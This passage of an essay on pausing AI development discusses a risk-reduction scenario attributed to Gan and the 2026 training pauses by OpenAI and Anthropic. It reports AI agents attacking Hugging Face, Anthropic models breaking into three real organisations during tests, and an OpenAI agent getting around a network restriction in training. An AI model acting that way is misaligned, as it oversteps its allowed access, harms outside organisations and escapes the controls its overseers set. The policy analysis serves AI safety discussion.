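Gan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that slowing down could provide a year or two for alignment, testing and research into what happens inside AI models. This is mainly a case for making AI safer, although testing would also show how dangerous AI is. Amodei also thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. In the table based on Gan's scenario, a two-year delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 18% if research removes 8.3% of the later hazard each month, but only to 59% if it removes 2%.

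The pauses that companies have carried out were shorter and had narrower aims. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both companies seem to have wanted mainly to contain the systems they already had.

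In September, an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. A pause in training only prevents new steps, and existing models can still do harm. By restricting the use of those models too, OpenAI also reduced the state hazard. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. If a delay is meant to lower the risk, this kind of condition suits it better than a fixed date, provided the company can tell whether the safeguards work.

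At the rate Gan assumes, two weeks of ordinary safety research would reduce later hazard by only about 4%. A pause that short is therefore worthwhile mainly when engineers have a specific fault to repair, such as a test environment that models can escape from.
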